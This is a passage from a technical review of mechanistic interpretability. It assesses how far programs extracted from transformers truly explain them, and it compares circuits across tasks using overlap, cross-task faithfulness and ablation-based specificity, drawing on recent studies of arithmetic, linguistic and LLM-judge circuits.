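Correct answers alone are not enough to identify the program either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Huang and colleagues' programs have better support than a guess based on answers alone, because each line comes from the model's weights and remained after pruning.

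A program line only renames edges, without explaining them, when the difficult part of the computation stays inside a learned matrix or function. One five-line D-RASP program checks whether a string of a's has an even length. It retrieves the position of the start marker, then passes that position and the current one to an element-wise function, which computes whether the string can end there. The method found no primitive for this function, so the line that distinguishes odd from even is still a piece of the original MLP. Testing inputs can show that the function gives the right answers, but not how it computes them.

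Line counts also don't show how large a program's tables are. One model learned to copy strings in which no pair of adjacent tokens occurs twice. In its final program, one line combines the current token with the two before it into a single variable. With 16 ordinary tokens, this variable has $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible values, and the next line compares them using a matrix with more than 16 million entries. A person can describe this matrix briefly, because it simply matches two neighbouring tokens and ignores the third, but the line count alone does not show whether such a description exists.

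An earlier checkpoint from the same training setup copied these strings just as well with a simpler program. It matched the two tokens separately and added the selectors, without using the large combined variable. A trained model therefore does not always solve a task in the shortest way.

Primitives are the clearest sign that a line is a real explanation, but they replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations in Huang and colleagues' published programs. Many of the remaining matrices have obvious patterns. In the sorting program, for example, each number attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself. That rule is much shorter than a table of all 150 numbers, but a person found it by looking at the matrix.

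Python functions may also move complexity elsewhere rather than remove it. Replacing the attention pattern of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small with a function that works directly from the text would make all 236 of the head's query and key edges unnecessary. But the function can call existing grammar-analysis software, which doesn't count towards its length. It also bypasses how the model decides where to attend. If a researcher patches the S-Inhibition Heads, the real head 9.9 changes its attention, but a function that reads only the sentence keeps predicting the same pattern. To explain the query edges, the function would have to take the S-Inhibition Heads' signals as input and respond to changes in them as the head does.

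## Comparing circuits across tasks

Researchers compare the circuits for different tasks to look for shared mechanisms, which they would need to describe only once. These circuits often have many components in common, but the model may need some of them for almost everything it does.

### Three kinds of comparison

Structural overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits' nodes or edges. Computing it requires no further runs of the model, but it counts every node or edge equally.

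Cross-task faithfulness is the usual faithfulness score, but with task B's circuit running on task A's prompts. All the clean and corrupted values come from task A, and task B supplies only the list of edges to keep.

Researchers can also ablate task B's circuit $C_B$ in the full model $N$ and measure how far accuracy on task A falls:

$$\Delta_{B \to A} = \mathrm{acc}_A(N) - \mathrm{acc}_A(N \setminus C_B).$$

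Running task B's circuit alone on task A tests whether the circuit is enough for A, while ablating it tests whether A needs it. The results can differ if, for example, the model has a backup path for A. B's circuit may then be enough for A even though the model can still perform A without it.

The comparisons can give very different results. In a made-up example, heads P, Q, R and S sit in four successive blocks between the embedding E and the output O.

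| Circuit | Edges |
|---|---|
| Task A | E→P, P→Q, Q→R, R→S, S→O |
| Task B | E→P, E→Q, P→R, Q→S, R→O, S→O |

The circuits use the same four heads, so their node IoU is 1, but they share only two of the nine edges found in either circuit, for an edge IoU of 0.22. Suppose task A needs a signal to pass through all four heads in order. B's circuit fails on task A because it has no edge from P to Q, but ablating B's heads also destroys performance on task A because both circuits use those heads. Node overlap and ablation suggest a shared mechanism, while edge overlap and transfer suggest separate ones, because the tasks use the same heads but connect them differently.

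### Early evidence of reuse

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with Colored Objects, in which the model names the colour of one object from a list. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits, and that combined circuits can represent more complex operations. Both groups took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that such studies did not rule out that the model needs those components for every task.

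*Have Faith in Faithfulness* had already shown in 2024 that the overlap between two circuits does not always match how well they transfer to each other's tasks. It compared nine tasks in GPT-2 small, using the smallest circuit for each task that reached 85% faithfulness. Every pair of circuits had a node IoU of about 0.25 or more, but edge IoU was often only 0.05 to 0.15. The circuits for three variants of Greater-Than overlapped much more, with a node IoU of at least 0.6 and an edge IoU of about 0.4, and worked well on each other's prompts.

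Across all task pairs, cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly with node overlap (0.86) and edge overlap (0.83). Overlap is less useful for predicting faithfulness when it is moderate. For example, the circuits for naming a category (as in "diamonds, and other") and naming a capital's country had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two Greater-Than variants had a similar node IoU, 0.64, and transferred well in both directions.

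Circuit size probably explains the asymmetry. The category circuit was much larger than the others, so it was more likely to contain the edges required for another task. IoU also counts every edge equally, however important it is. Two circuits that share the crucial edge from the embedding to the first MLP and little else may transfer better than two that share many minor edges. Weighting the overlap by edge scores could help, if researchers published the scores with their circuits.

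### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines whether circuits are consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (removing a circuit harms its own task more than others). The study covers six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, the multiple-choice colour questions from MIB, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC. It uses two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

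The researchers scored components with EAP-IG and with RelP, which uses a modified gradient that treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the top 10% of components. The task circuit contains every component that appeared in at least half of these sets. They then repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons instead of heads and whole MLP blocks.

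To measure specificity, they set a circuit's outputs to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. The specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_{A \to A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_{B \to A}.$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
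|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that is in the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean overlap between two tasks | 0.56 | About 0.38 | At most 0.12 | At most 0.12 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of neuron circuits. The 5.4-point average gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

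IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is not surprising, since neuron circuits leave out attention heads and the manual IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of heads. Leaving out heads also means that the comparison between components and neurons changes both the size of the units and whether attention can be part of the circuit.

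The researchers also tried features from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations with a small number of active features. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with average gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of each task's original accuracy. The feature circuits were somewhat more consistent (17.3% against 9.4%) and about a tenth of the size.

For IOI, removing the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%. But removing each sentence's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides the probability by more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the features common to many IOI sentences encode the template, while the features that identify the name vary from sentence to sentence. A circuit built from the most consistent features can therefore omit the ones that perform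 the task.

### The role of MLP blocks

EAP-IG's component circuits overlap so much mainly because they contain so many MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, these blocks make up 4% of the components but 26% to 49% of each task circuit. All six of that model's circuits share three attention heads and 14 MLP blocks.

In Gemma 2 2B, a large overlap between circuits is almost unavoidable. The model has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG keeps 24 components per example, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks on average. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an IoU of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are.

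This also makes the 0.7-point specificity gap hard to interpret. In all five models, the EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks, and a model without them can probably do very little. If removing any of the circuits destroys performance on every task, the gap has to be close to zero, even if some heads in each circuit are specific to one task. Removing a smaller circuit does less damage, and when the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

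The same problem affects the test of whether a circuit matters. The study compares the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of components outside it, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But when a circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, too few remain to form such a set.

### Language and arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked whether LLMs use separate circuits for language and arithmetic. They took the question from neuroscience, since some patients with severe grammatical impairments can still do arithmetic. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, keeping 2.5% of the edges each time.

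Several tasks differ in only one respect. One asks for the result of an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3", another asks for the same calculation in words, and a third asks the model to spell out the expression without calculating anything. Two parsing tasks ask which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence. These are some of the cross-task faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B:

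| Circuit from | Calculation | Calculation in words | Spelling out | Sentence parsing | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

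The two calculation circuits were interchangeable and had relatively high edge overlap, although one was found using prompts with numerals and the other using prompts with words. This is good evidence that the circuits depend on the calculation and not just on the prompt's vocabulary. The calculation circuits were useless for subject-verb agreement, and the two parsing circuits did poorly on each other's task (0.14 and 0.18).

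Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. The separation is weaker when linguistic circuits are tested on arithmetic than when arithmetic circuits are tested on linguistic tasks. The agreement circuit scored 0.24 on calculation, 40% of the calculation circuit's own score. The circuits for gendered pronouns and for naming categories scored similarly, at 0.23 and 0.29. Testing random circuits of the same size would help show whether these scores reflect shared computation or just the effect of keeping any reasonably important edges.

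The linguistic tasks don't form a single group either. Sentence parsing and subject-verb agreement barely transfer to each other, while sentence parsing and spelling out an arithmetic expression transfer at 0.47 and 0.45. Prompt format may explain this better than subject matter. The parsing and spelling-out prompts both give an instruction about a piece of text, as in "The spelled-out form of", while the agreement prompt is the start of an ordinary sentence.

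Some of the transfer also depended on circuit size and how the answers were scored. When Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less well, probably because the fixed 2.5% had included edges that spelling didn't need. In the arithmetic parsing task, they originally scored only the first token of the answer. When they scored the whole answer, most of the linguistic circuits did worse.

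The study did not ablate one task's circuit while testing another. Two circuits that fail to transfer could still depend on the same essential components, as in the four-head example.

### Models that grade text

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text, which are commonly used to evaluate the output of other models. Such a model may give a text a middling score out of 5 but reject it when asked for a yes or no. To find out why, they traced circuits for five kinds of judgement: grammar, logical entailment, similarity of meaning, the quality of a chatbot's answer, and the sentiment of a review. For each, they used one prompt asking for a rating from 1 to 5 and another asking for a category.

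One study used PEAP, the position-aware version of EAP, on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and rating task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference between the clean and corrupted ratings.

In Gemma 3 12B, 200-edge circuits for different rating tasks shared 49% to 62% of their components in three comparisons, and 16% to 42% of their edges in six. Random edges would overlap by only a few percent. But the 49% comes from comparing the circuits for grammar and chatbot answer quality. The chatbot circuit recovered almost none of the model's ratings, so its overlap with the grammar circuit is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

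Feldhus and colleagues use the name "Latent Evaluator" for the intersection of a rating circuit and the matching category circuit. They propose that this shared core forms the judgement and that separate late components turn the judgement into a number or a word. To test this, they recorded the core's activations on a prompt that the model rated highly, then inserted them while the model processed a category prompt that would normally get a negative answer.

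In Qwen 2.5 7B, this changed the answer to the positive category in at least 99% of cases on entailment, similarity and chatbot answers, but it worked at least half the time in only eight of the 24 combinations that Feldhus and colleagues tested. On entailment, the success rate was below 5% in the other four models. They attribute the failures to the output components, partly because steering the core along a single direction could still change the output. They acknowledge that a failure could also mean the core's activations are specific to one format.

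They also removed the core and tested the models' general knowledge. In four of the five models, which they call modular, this usually did less harm than removing a random set of components of the same size. The harm could still be severe. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the core (one head and nine MLP blocks) lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, while removing random sets lowered it to 20%. On a test of pure factual recall, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 4.7% without the core and to 3.4% without the random sets.

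The random sets may also have been too easy to beat. The core lies mostly in the middle and late layers, while the random components could come from anywhere outside it, including early MLP blocks that the model needs for every task. The damage from random sets also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points across three sets for Qwen 2.5 14B on the clinical questions. Random sets from the same layers as the core would be a better control.

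### Why do circuits share parts?

Four explanations for shared parts make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| General-purpose computation | Removing the shared parts also harms unrelated tasks |
| Coarse units | Overlap falls when researchers use smaller units |
| Similar prompts | Overlap falls when researchers reword one task |
| Bias in the search method | Another method finds a different amount of overlap |

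There is good evidence that some of the shared parts are general-purpose. EAP-IG's component circuits overlap even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, one of the three heads common to all six Llama circuits sends most of its attention to the start-of-text token. Another attends to whatever matters for the task, such as the digits in addition or the names in IOI. That head may be doing the same kind of retrieval each time, which would be a shared mechanism, but attention patterns alone don't show this.

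Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits for two sets of factual questions, one about whether claims are true and the other requiring several facts. With 200 edges, these circuits contained between 49% and 92% of the judgement core's components in the two models they tested, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the core is not exclusive to grading text. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that answering a factual question may involve judging whether a statement is right. Alternatively, the core may contain components that most tasks use.

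Coarse units increase overlap. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons and still share the block. Overlap between tasks is much lower for neurons, but this alone doesn't prove that the tasks use separate mechanisms, because neuron circuits vary a lot even within one task. The specificity gaps of 27 to 29 points are stronger evidence that they do, since they measure the effect on behaviour.

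Prompt format strongly affects which edges a circuit contains. On Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions for three rating tasks, and 54% to 75% of edges still overlapped with the original circuit. When they also renamed labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:", the overlap fell to between 42% and 56%. The overlap between different rating tasks with the original prompts was 24% to 49%. Changing a few labels can therefore alter a circuit almost as much as changing the task. A good control would vary the task and the format separately, as Kisako and colleagues did with numerals and words.

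In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the choice of search method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, whereas circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. Part of the disagreement between the methods may come from the direction of patching, because the paper used RelP to estimate the effect of denoising, and noising and denoising favour different components.

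The choice of method can also change how similar two tasks appear. When Feldhus and colleagues replaced PEAP's gradient with one similar to RelP's, edge overlap between rating tasks on Gemma 3 12B rose from 16–42% to 52–57%. ACDC's circuits for entailment shared only 2% to 5% of their edges with the gradient-based ones, although this comparison used only ten pairs of prompts because of the compute required. Cross-task overlap from one method should therefore be compared with both the overlap between methods on one task and the overlap between random edge sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

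### Removing the shared parts

If the shared parts are general-purpose, removing them might leave a smaller circuit that explains what is distinctive about a task, though this remainder usually cannot run by itself. In the example with four heads, removing the two shared edges from task A's circuit leaves P→Q→R→S with no connection to the input or the output. Researchers can still ablate the remainder in the full model to test whether its effect is specific to the task.

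*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared tasks using the components that appeared in every example's circuit. For each pair of tasks, the researchers separately removed the components shared by both circuits and those found in only one. Removing the shared components hurt performance most on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in addition's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, but only 25% on average on the other tasks.

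Subtraction did not produce a task-specific circuit for any of the other five tasks. Removing the remaining components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and the colour questions, it did little more damage than removing random components. The researchers suggest that the remaining components either reflect errors in the scores or help with the task but cannot support it alone. The Boolean result is hard to interpret because most of the intact models were not far above chance on that task.

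The heads left after subtraction also depend on which circuit researchers subtract. Feldhus and colleagues compared rating and category prompts for grammar on Gemma 3 12B and found 17 attention heads: three in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the category circuit. Subtracting one circuit from the other removes the three shared heads, which may judge the grammar, and leaves heads that depend on the answer format. To isolate the judgement, researchers would have to subtract a circuit for a different task with the same answer format, then check that disabling the remaining heads harms grammar judgements in both formats but leaves the other task intact.
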